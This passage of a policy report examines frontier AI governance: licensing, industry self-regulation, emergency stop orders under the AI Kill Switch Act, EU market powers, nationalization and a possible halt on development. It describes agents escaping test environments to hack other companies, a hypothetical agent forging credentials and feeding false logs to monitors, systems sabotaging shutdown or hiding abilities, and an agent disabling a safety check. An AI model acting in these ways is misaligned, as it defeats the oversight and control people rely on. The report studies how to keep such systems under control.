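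Sexton would apply the requirement to any company, American or foreign, that releases a frontier model in the United States. That would influence a Chinese company that wanted American customers, but not one that only posted its weights online. OpenAI would, at a minimum, bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation.

### Release may be too late

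A license for public release would not have covered the internal model behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face. Several of the proposals include some oversight of internal models, but none requires a company to get approval before using a new one internally. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also assess internal use. OpenAI's blueprint would have outside assessors check internal models periodically, and the unsigned November paper would station federal examiners in the companies while they build their models.

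A government could license the developer as well as the model, much as it licenses banks and reactor operators. To keep its license, a company would have to show that it tests models in secure environments, monitors its agents and protects its model weights. The check before release could then be shorter, because the examiners would already know the company and its model. But the power to close a company is far greater than the power to delay a product, and even licensing a single model raises constitutional questions.

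### Letting the industry write the rules

Governments sometimes leave this kind of work to a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a public agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American brokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules.

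An AI version would have expertise from the start and funding from its members. It could update a test in weeks, while a public agency might need months. It could do well at tasks like Anthropic's work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. Developers would also have good reason to report rivals that cut corners.

But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single firm can easily control it. Only six companies signed the White House accord in September, and a group that small could agree on rules that are easy for all of them to meet or too expensive for another company to follow. The coalition behind the September letter opposes letting companies set binding safety standards at all.

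A supervising agency could reduce these dangers by approving every rule, appointing outsiders to most seats on the industry body's board and running some tests of its own. To do that well, the agency would need much of the expertise that self-regulation was meant to let it do without. An industry body therefore seems better suited to developing tests than to deciding whether one of its own members may release a model.

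## Should a government be able to order a running model shut down?

A license determines whether a developer may release a model, but a model that passed every test may still turn out to be dangerous. To act at that point, a government needs an emergency stop order. The United States has no law written for such orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the 18-day shutdown of June 2026 a "global kill switch" in practice. He criticizes the lack of standards behind it and argues that Congress should set them and define a process.

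### What a stop order would require

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible switches at every level from one internet address to a whole data center. The company that can operate a given switch may not be the model's developer.

| Order | What the developer needs | What a cloud provider may have to do |
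| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow the service | Limits on requests or computing power | Assign fewer chips to the model |
| Cut off some users | Records linking requests to accounts | Block the same customers if it resells the model |
| Remove an ability | A filter, or a way to take away a tool such as web access | Apply the same change to the copies it runs |
| Suspend the model | A way to stop answering everyone while keeping the weights | Stop serving its copies |
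| Halt every copy | A complete list of where the model runs, including internal use | Find and stop the machines, even if its customer objects |

Companies already sell tools for narrower shutdowns. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. The tool then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

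Halting every copy is much harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over this copy, so ordering the developer to act would achieve nothing.

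Officials would then have to turn to the data center's operator, who might refuse to act without a court order. They could try to disconnect the building from the internet, but they would have to reach many private companies, and one missed connection could leave the agent online. Cutting the electricity might not work either. In two recent events, data centers kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly today, and concede that doing so would probably be useless against an agent that could move to other machines faster than officials could find it.

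An order to the developer can't stop other people from running a model whose weights have been stolen or published. Axios mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security to address this with AI chips that won't run without valid authorization. Such chips could stop a stolen model, though not one running on older hardware. Whoever issued the authorizations could also switch off much harmless computing.

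### The AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a formal shutdown power.

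The bill applies to companies that offer a model to others through an API or hosted service, if they and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing used to develop the model must also be worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the model in the earlier compute example, with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, would need about 67 million chip-hours, or $167 million, which is above the threshold. If the price halved, the same computing would cost $83 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though it would be no safer. CISA could correct for this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

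A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop its model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

The secretary of homeland security would issue a stop order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. They would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, but the bill doesn't set how strong the evidence must be. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance. The secretary would also have to report the order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

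It also doesn't set an end date for the order. If an order arrives at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider. If it waits until then, the secretary has until the following Monday to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal. Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the court has no deadline to rule. A company that defied the order could owe up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

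Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened, but AI is one of the few subjects where the parties have found common ground.

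### Which incidents would count

The bill lists four kinds of incident. In the first three, the system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides an ability, intention or action from its monitors, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The fourth is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

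That exception may exclude the attack that prompted the bill, since it began inside one of OpenAI's tests. Officials could argue that the attack wasn't red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment, because the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It also applies only to models that a company offers to others, and most of the July activity came from an internal model. Congress could fix both problems by covering internal models and ending the exception as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

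The bill would also have been little use to the officials who worried about Fable 5 in June, because a jailbreak that has hurt nobody isn't a covered incident. When a person deliberately misuses a model, officials might have to wait for the deaths or the $100 million of damage before acting.

In other respects the list is very broad. A programming agent that switches off a safety check to finish its work sooner could count as a loss of control, because the bill requires no minimum harm for that category. A sensible official would respond with a small fix. The proportionality rule also supports a limited response, but it leaves a lot to CISA's judgment.

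### The European Union's slower power

The European Union can already take models off its market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider if it doesn't comply. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first and make the provider's promises binding.

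The Commission could act on its own evaluation of a model, without waiting for a particular kind of incident. But its procedure is meant for enforcing product rules and is poorly suited to stopping an agent within hours. A withdrawal would also apply only to the European market, so the model could keep running in Virginia for customers elsewhere. Under the American bill, penalties would reach $600 million, the maximum EU fine in the earlier example, after 30 days of noncompliance.

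The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters cited on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation wouldn't itself take any model offline, and a fine or changes to the companies' testing seem much more likely than a withdrawal.

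The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law doesn't cover these tests because it exempts research. The AI Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for trials of a system for its intended purpose, so it may not cover the break-in to another company's servers, since nobody intended the agents to escape. The Commission may have a better case if a released model took part. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the agent that attacked Hugging Face as a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased model. If the GPT model was already on sale in Europe, it would be hard to treat its use as pure research.

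### Who decides, what stops and when

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The American bill only partly answers these questions.

The bill does name a decision maker. CISA knows about cyberattacks and infrastructure, but the government's experts in testing frontier models work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. Consulting the commerce secretary doesn't guarantee that those experts see the evidence. A better bill would require their written assessment, with a very short deadline. It would also cover more companies. The firm that Colgan and colleagues imagine would probably earn far less than $500 million from its agent, so the secretary couldn't order it to do anything. Colgan and colleagues also criticize current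 proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

The bill lets officials choose what to switch off, from one account to the entire system. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident comes from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. Those are good questions, but officials would need to have worked out many of the answers in advance.

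Frazier's objection is most persuasive on the question of when an order is justified, because the officials who want a shutdown would also judge whether the evidence for it was good enough. Congress could set a low standard, such as reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, for a narrow order lasting a day or two, and require much stronger evidence for a long shutdown. Requiring near certainty from the start would make the power useless in an emergency.

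CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects instead that a mandatory switch is a deliberate weak point. In 1993, the National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with guaranteed government access. The following year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The op-ed accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since the danger with a kill switch is that someone uses it to shut systems down, perhaps in banking, power or water.

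The bill leaves the shutdown switch with the company, though, and a company that serves a model over the internet can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would therefore add little danger for such services. The objection would be much stronger against remote switches built into chips or customers' own equipment.

### The people who depend on the model

In an op-ed, Congressman Ted Lieu compares a stop order to a food recall and cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. That figure is weak evidence of whether voters want the government to decide when companies use that ability. The recall comparison also leaves out how much people may depend on a single model. Shoppers can buy another brand of lettuce, but a hospital that has reorganized its record-keeping around one model can't replace it quickly.

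In an invented example, an incident has a 5% chance of becoming a $20 billion disaster within three days. A full shutdown would prevent 80% of the expected harm and cost users $200 million a day. Blocking only hacking tasks would prevent 60% and cost $20 million a day.

| Three-day order | Expected harm prevented | Cost to users | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full shutdown | $800 million | $600 million | $200 million |
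| Block hacking tasks | $600 million | $60 million | $540 million |

Both orders are worthwhile, but the narrow one is better. But if the possible disaster would cost $200 billion, the full shutdown is much better, because it would prevent $8 billion of expected harm, while the narrow order would prevent $6 billion. A government that could only block particular tasks would lack the better option in the worst cases.

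Shutting down a model also takes it away from security teams, which can make everyone else less safe. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the June shutdown reckless partly for this reason. It also points out that similar abilities were already available elsewhere. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, a difference too small to mean much. Attackers could switch to another model, but so could defenders if they had one ready. The argument against a shutdown is also weaker when the model itself is out of control, because the defenders' tool may then be the source of the attack.

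### Narrower, rehearsed and temporary orders

Lieu describes his bill's response as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when lesser measures are not enough. But the bill only directs CISA to consider requiring a graduated system when it writes the rules, including moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A hospital could then keep working with an older model, unless that model had the same flaw.

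Congress could require graduated orders, but it shouldn't make officials try every milder measure first, because an agent that was copying itself could escape in the meantime. The law should require officials to choose the least disruptive measure that is likely to work in time, even if that means starting with a full shutdown.

The bill requires no drills. Twice a year, for example, a developer could suspend one model in one region for an hour, have its cloud partners stop their copies, and measure how long the shutdown took. Hospitals and utilities would learn whether their backups worked, and officials would learn whom to call. The drill would cause some disruption, but a planned hour of it is much better than discovering a forgotten copy during an attack.

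Automatic expiry would deal with orders that outlast their justification. In the invented example, officials might be right to order the first three days, but keeping the model off for another 15 would cost $3 billion. If the shutdown still prevented 80% of the harm from a possible $20 billion disaster, the extension would be worthwhile only if the chance of that disaster during those 15 days was above about 19%.

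An order could expire after 72 hours unless officials renewed it with new or better evidence. June's shutdown would have needed five renewals, each requiring the Commerce Department to explain what danger remained and what Anthropic still had to fix. A judge could review every renewal, and do so in private if disclosing the evidence would help attackers. Some dangers will last longer than 72 hours, and an uncooperative developer might try to wait out the deadline instead of repairing its model. In such cases, the judge could extend the order until the repair passed a specified test.

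## Should the state own or run frontier AI development?

A stop order overrides only one of a company's decisions. A government that owned the company could also influence what it trained and how carefully, and a government that built the models itself wouldn't have to compel anyone. In 2026, American politicians and writers on the left and right discussed some form of public ownership. They used "nationalization" to mean anything from a small government shareholding to a single government laboratory.

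### From a small stake to a single project

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who sets safety rules | Who profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority stake | The company | The company, within the law | Mostly private shareholders |
| Half or majority stake | The company | A board on which the state can block or decide | Public and private owners, by share |
| Contracts and security rules | The company, perhaps at guarded sites | Officials, through contract terms and orders | Private shareholders |
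| Public-private consortium | A joint body or its members | A joint board | Members, by agreed shares |
| Single government project | The state | The state | The treasury, if the state sells access |

*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds. OpenAI's share would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to figures quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). That is roughly $125 per American. The stake would carry far too few votes to stop a release, and it might even weaken regulation, because the government would lose money whenever its own officials took OpenAI's models offline. Techdirt's Mike Masnick sees the offer as a cut Trump wants in return for leaving the companies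 alone. Such stakes are no longer unusual. Fortune (2026) reports a Cato Institute estimate that the administration already has them in 20 companies, though others dispute the number.

Control through contracts and security rules, often called soft nationalization, can give the government much more power over a company than a small ownership stake. In June, the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models taken offline worldwide without owning any of the company. *What AI nationalization could really look like* describes this kind of control as easier and cheaper for Washington than taking over a company. The contracts may not buy much influence, and the government's legal powers matter more. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* points out that the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were worth at most $200 million each, which is little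 to companies that spend billions. Soft nationalization also makes responsibility unclear, since after an accident the company can blame the government's instructions and officials can blame the company.

In a consortium, governments and companies would own the project together. Belfield's proposals include an American-led partnership of this kind with allies. The research group Forethought has discussed using Intelsat as a model, which would mean treating powerful AI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium that owned communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the American member, a private company that Congress had created, started with about 61%. Allies might accept a similar deal for AI if it guaranteed them access, though after June they would probably want protection against an American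 veto.

A single national project could take over existing companies, start from nothing or contract with private partners. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a successful project would probably also have to prevent unauthorized development elsewhere, or it would be one more competitor. The project could do this, for instance, by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries.

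### Sanders's half

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who has also proposed banning superintelligence, wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the public should share the wealth because the companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and research, mostly without permission or payment. He also wants the public to have a say because AI smarter than people "could eventually function independently, with potentially catastrophic consequences".

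He introduced his bill on June 18. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity, in shares. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI business, so that the public would own half of only that part. Seven commissioners would manage the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would be for an expert in AI safety and another for someone representing public safety.

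This might reduce catastrophic risk. In the earlier liability example, the private firm released its model because it couldn't lose more than it owned. A commissioner acting for the whole public would weigh the fund's $10 billion share of the profit against $100 billion of expected harm and vote against the release.

But shareholders rarely vote on product launches. In his article, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each company's board, which would matter more than the shares. The bill's summary mentions only voting shares, although the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, reads the text as giving the commission all the governance rights attached to them. The commissioners would also have to promote financial solvency and pay out 5% of the fund's value every year, so they too would have reasons to want a profitable release.

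That payout could also erode their control. Sanders's summary values the fund at $7 trillion, so a 5% payout would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. Many of the most valuable AI companies make no profit (Fortune, 2026), and shares that pay no dividends produce no cash. If the fund had to sell 5% of its shares each year to pay the public, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten.

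Sanders says the public can't lose money on the stock because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." That is true of the shares the public receives, but investors in the next AI company would know that it could lose equity too. A startup with $199 million in AI revenue would keep all its equity, while one with $201 million would lose half. Some startups would stay small or raise less money.

According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The incoming Democratic Congress may be friendlier, but Trump could still veto it. He does like a milder version, and said in June that the public could become "a partner with the companies" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

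Some socialists doubt nationalization for other reasons. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a publicly owned industry, and says workers whose jobs are at risk may be the largest stakeholders. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI a weapon against labor no matter who owns it.

### Sacks, Thierer and Ackerman

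On June 5, Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wrote on X that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with predictions of job losses. But he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He said a central government AI would have "even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior" than a central bank digital currency, and that officials could use it to rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behavior.

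This is a serious objection to a state that runs the only good model. It applies much less to a government that owns 5% of OpenAI, because users who distrusted ChatGPT could switch to a competitor. Keeping AI private wouldn't remove the danger, because officials can press a company to slant its answers even if the state owns none of it.

Adam Thierer objects to nationalization mainly on economic grounds. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work. He argues that under state ownership, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would have more reason to seek political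 favor. He notes that some leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. To give the public a share of AI's wealth or protect it from AI's risks, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument is persuasive about money, because a tax on profits could pay for the same checks without giving officials a say in products. It is weaker on catastrophic risk. Markets reveal what works partly by letting companies fail, which is a good method only when everyone else survives the failure. General rules might solve this problem without public ownership, but they would have to be stricter than any Congress has considered so far.

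In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for full state ownership, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Anthropic supports a bill that would let regulators block models that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which Ackerman reads as permission to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because other laws would still apply to smaller disasters.

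Ackerman (2026) replied to readers who took the column for a bailout proposal in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, writing that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He considers confiscation a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to carry it out. The Act is poorly suited to that, because companies that take defense contracts under it get paid and keep their shares. The Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and half of OpenAI alone would cost $426 billion at its March valuation.

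Confiscation wouldn't by itself reduce the risk that Hubinger puts at 10%. The same researchers might build the same systems for the state instead. Those systems would be safer only if the state then slowed the work or did it better.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them and turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Buying a failed company would be far cheaper than buying a successful one. But a company is most tempted to cut corners when it is running out of money, so the government might take over just after the most dangerous period.

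### The case for one project

Altman said in March that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. Altman added that nationalization didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reports.

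The main safety argument for a single project is that it would have no domestic rivals to race. It could set one rule for when to stop, and it could pause without giving an advantage to a less cautious American company. It might also take fewer gambles. Suppose three companies each train a system with an independent 2% chance of permanently escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9%. A single project that trained one system just as carefully would face a 2% chance.

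The advantage disappears if the project is three times as reckless as each company, which could happen if its leaders thought they were losing to China. It also shrinks if all three companies share a hidden flaw, because their failures would tend to occur together. Three companies also have three chances to find a method that makes everyone's systems safer, provided they share it.

Security is another argument for state control. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, accept that a single project could be harder to steal from because it would have fewer places to attack. The government could guard the model's weights like nuclear secrets, on computers with no internet connection. But then the model couldn't serve hospitals or programmers, and every connection to customers would bring back some of the risk. The state could also keep the companies separate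 and help each one protect its weights.

Finally, some people favor state control because nobody elected Sam Altman or Dario Amodei to decide how much risk everyone should bear. That is a good reason for public control of the biggest decisions, but a licensing agency or a court could provide some of that control without the state owning or running the labs.

### The case against it

If a single state project did all American frontier development, a mistake in its monitoring or safety theory would affect all of that work, and fewer people would be able to notice. In June, Anthropic was able to check the official account of the Fable 5 jailbreak against eight other models. If the state owned the only frontier model and classified the results, nobody outside could make that comparison. Inspectors such as METR would need security clearances, which the government could withdraw.

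A single project could also intensify the international race, though Hadshar and Davidson think the effect could go either way. If the United States moved faster and built a large lead, it might be under less pressure to hurry, but China might respond by speeding up its own work. Centralizing might also slow the United States down through bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas. The best of several rival companies may well be better run than the organization that replaces them.

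The most serious objection to state control is that it could concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, an exploratory note, suggests that if AI began improving itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. This would happen only if rivals couldn't match the jump in ability, and few others would then be powerful enough to restrain whoever ran the project. Private companies could gain the same power, but several companies overseen by a separate government would be harder for one group to capture.

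Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guess it would be bad, mainly because of this concentration of power. They would rather people improve both possible arrangements than push for a single project. Forethought published their paper as a rough research note, so their guess deserves less weight than their list of considerations.

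### What a safer government project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralized American AGI project should be run if one is ever created, but takes no position on whether it is likely or desirable. She assumes that AGI could arrive this decade, that it would pose extreme risks if built carelessly, and that nobody yet knows how hard alignment, or making such systems behave as intended, will be. She therefore argues that the project should keep measuring that difficulty, stay able to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens if it succeeds.

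She drew on interviews with experts to recommend seven safety features. The right-hand column shows what each would have to do in the worst case.

| Feature | Main recommendation | If alignment proves very hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities quickly and can dissent safely | Leaders learn early that the methods are failing |
| Pause protocols | Technical staff can halt training at once | Short pauses become long ones |
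| Board oversight | Independent experts must approve each major step | The board keeps refusing |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | The estimates justify stopping |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for crises | The United States tells China it has paused and seeks a treaty |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check limits on AI | Each side can confirm that the other has stopped |
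| Automated research plan | The board limits how much AI may speed up AI research | AI researchers work on safety within strict limits |

Reports would be due at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever a listed ability appeared, and whenever the project's effective computing power, which also counts gains from better methods, had grown by a set factor. Company policies at the time used factors of 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind, which would trigger six, three and two reports during a hundredfold increase. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for rushing urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

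A junior employee who feared an imminent disaster could stop a training run through a single contact person, much as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt, and more senior people would have to approve each extension. A saboteur could use this power to cause some delays, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that risk because danger might develop faster than managers could meet. The president could also order a halt.

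A civilian board with legal power from Congress would have to approve each step by a supermajority. The technical team would present a safety case before training, after the main stage of training, before internal use and before each expansion of a model's access. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe. One of her models for the board is the one that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five members and no more than three from one party. If the AI board copied this and required four votes, one party couldn't approve a dangerous step alone.

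If alignment is fairly easy, these checks would take some time and catch ordinary mistakes. If it is hard, the team wouldn't be able to write a convincing safety case, and the project would have to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight case for systems much more advanced than today's, so she thinks pauses are likely.

That is the most demanding part of her plan, because a government would probably start such a project to beat China, and its leaders would have to accept a halt just when they seemed close to winning. She tries to make this easier by separating the people who assess Chinese progress from those who build the system, since builders might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Verification would also help, because leaders are more likely to stop if they can check that a rival has stopped. Both measures are sensible, but a president who wanted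 to continue could still appoint agreeable board members or ask Congress to change the law.

Her plan also includes preparing for the risk that a group inside the project uses its AI to seize power. She leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope, so a project with all seven features would still be open to Hadshar and Davidson's main objection.

### What the Manhattan Project can teach

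In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original project built an atomic bomb in about three years and had some 130,000 workers at its peak. That is good evidence that the American government can concentrate money and talent on a hard technical problem.

The Manhattan Project's record on caution is much less encouraging. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that several of its scientists later blamed the hurry on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. Its leaders also accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. People who believe a rival is close behind will take risks they would otherwise refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a similar danger in the panic over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Later analysis suggested that R1's performance could have been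 predicted from existing trends.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project could give advice but had no vote. The Interim Committee, a civilian-led body that advised the president on atomic energy, consulted four physicists who weren't full members. In the Franck Report and a petition by Leo Szilard, other scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan, but they failed to change the decision. This is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants experts on the AI board to have binding votes.

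The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to what the state would add to AI development. In 1942, no company was building atomic bombs, so the government had to create the industry. Today private investors already fund frontier AI, and a takeover might disrupt working teams more than it helped them. The government was also the bomb's only customer, while hundreds of millions of people use AI models. A project as secret as the Manhattan Project would have to take the best models away from them or run a huge public service alongside its secret work. The AI Now Institute adds that earlier national monopolies didn't necessarily make a country more competitive.

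The comparison also makes government secrecy look more protective than it would be for AI. Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium before it could test a close copy in 1949. Someone who stole a model's weights would have a finished product and need only the chips to run it.

A bomb test also showed clearly whether the bomb worked, whereas a model that passes every test may still misbehave later, when it has a better opportunity. The physicists could stop once they had a weapon, but an AI project has no such natural end because each system can help build the next.

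The Interim Committee first met in May 1945, about two months before the first bomb test, and Congress didn't settle who would control atomic energy until the following year. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of an AI project to work out much earlier how they could use a decisive lead without resorting to violence, taking away rivals' sovereignty or provoking an attack. She admits this may be impossible, and if it is, she wants them to put diplomacy ahead of winning.

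## Should some AI development be capped or banned, and can one country do it alone?

Hastings-Woodhouse's state project would have to halt if its staff couldn't show that the next system was safe. People who want caps or bans would apply the same rule to everyone. They argue that good behavior in a test is weak evidence of how a much more capable system will behave, since it may recognize the test and act differently once it has a real opportunity. If such a system permanently escaped human control, nobody could fix the mistake and try again. They conclude that only a limit on building such systems would reduce the risk.

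How convincing this is depends on how good tests can get. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of being a system that would escape for good, and tests catch half of those systems. The remaining risk is 2.5% per generation, or 22% over ten generations. If tests caught 99%, the total would be only 0.5%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but 99% is hard to believe today because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring this danger.

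A cap would also delay any medicines and discoveries that more capable systems would produce. Safety researchers would have only weaker models to study, and criminals could still misuse existing models.

### What a halt would involve

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt. In his paper, though, he asks the narrower question of whether major governments could still restrain frontier development if they came to believe that taking it further was too dangerous.

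In his plan, governments forbid training AI with more than a set amount of compute. They move all sizable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track new chips to make sure they go nowhere else. They also restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on general abilities or on training one model across many sites. Each country enforces these rules at home and lets the others check that it does.

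The aim is to prevent anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" system. Barnett's definition covers a system that can directly cause catastrophic harm, one that can substantially help develop such a system, and one that somebody could modify to do either. This is much broader than a list of weapons-related abilities, since it would include a harmless-looking model that is very good at AI research.

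Barnett wants to act before training because nobody knows how to prove that a model has been deleted. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and the developer is well placed to keep one secretly. Even if a state trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, its rivals would have reason to doubt that it had.

Barnett doesn't consider today's models catastrophically dangerous, so the plan would let people keep using them, which makes it far cheaper. That assumption is now less secure because METR's November estimates suggest that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work. Today's models may already be helping substantially to develop the next few generations. If they are, and those generations would be dangerous, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how companies train them.

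### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible. The middle column gives his subjective ratings, and the right-hand column shows which developments have already begun and which are still predictions.

| Development | Could governments reverse it? | Evidence or forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty | Evidence, including large-scale smuggling |
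| New chips come from factories nobody tracks | With difficulty | Forecast, since few factories can make them |
| Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Yes | Forecast, since the monitoring is still at an early stage |
| Developers train one model across many small sites | With difficulty | Some evidence, since companies keep publishing better methods |
| Training becomes more efficient | Almost impossible | Evidence, though estimates of the speed vary widely |
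| Longer reasoning or a new approach makes training compute matter less | Almost impossible | Evidence for longer reasoning, forecast for a new approach |
| Forbidden research continues | With difficulty | Forecast, since no such ban exists |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Forecast, though AI already speeds up AI research |
| Someone publishes or steals its weights | Almost impossible | Forecast, based on leaks of weaker models |
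| A dangerous model copies itself and spreads | Almost impossible | Forecast |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | Evidence of heavy use, forecast of resistance to limits |
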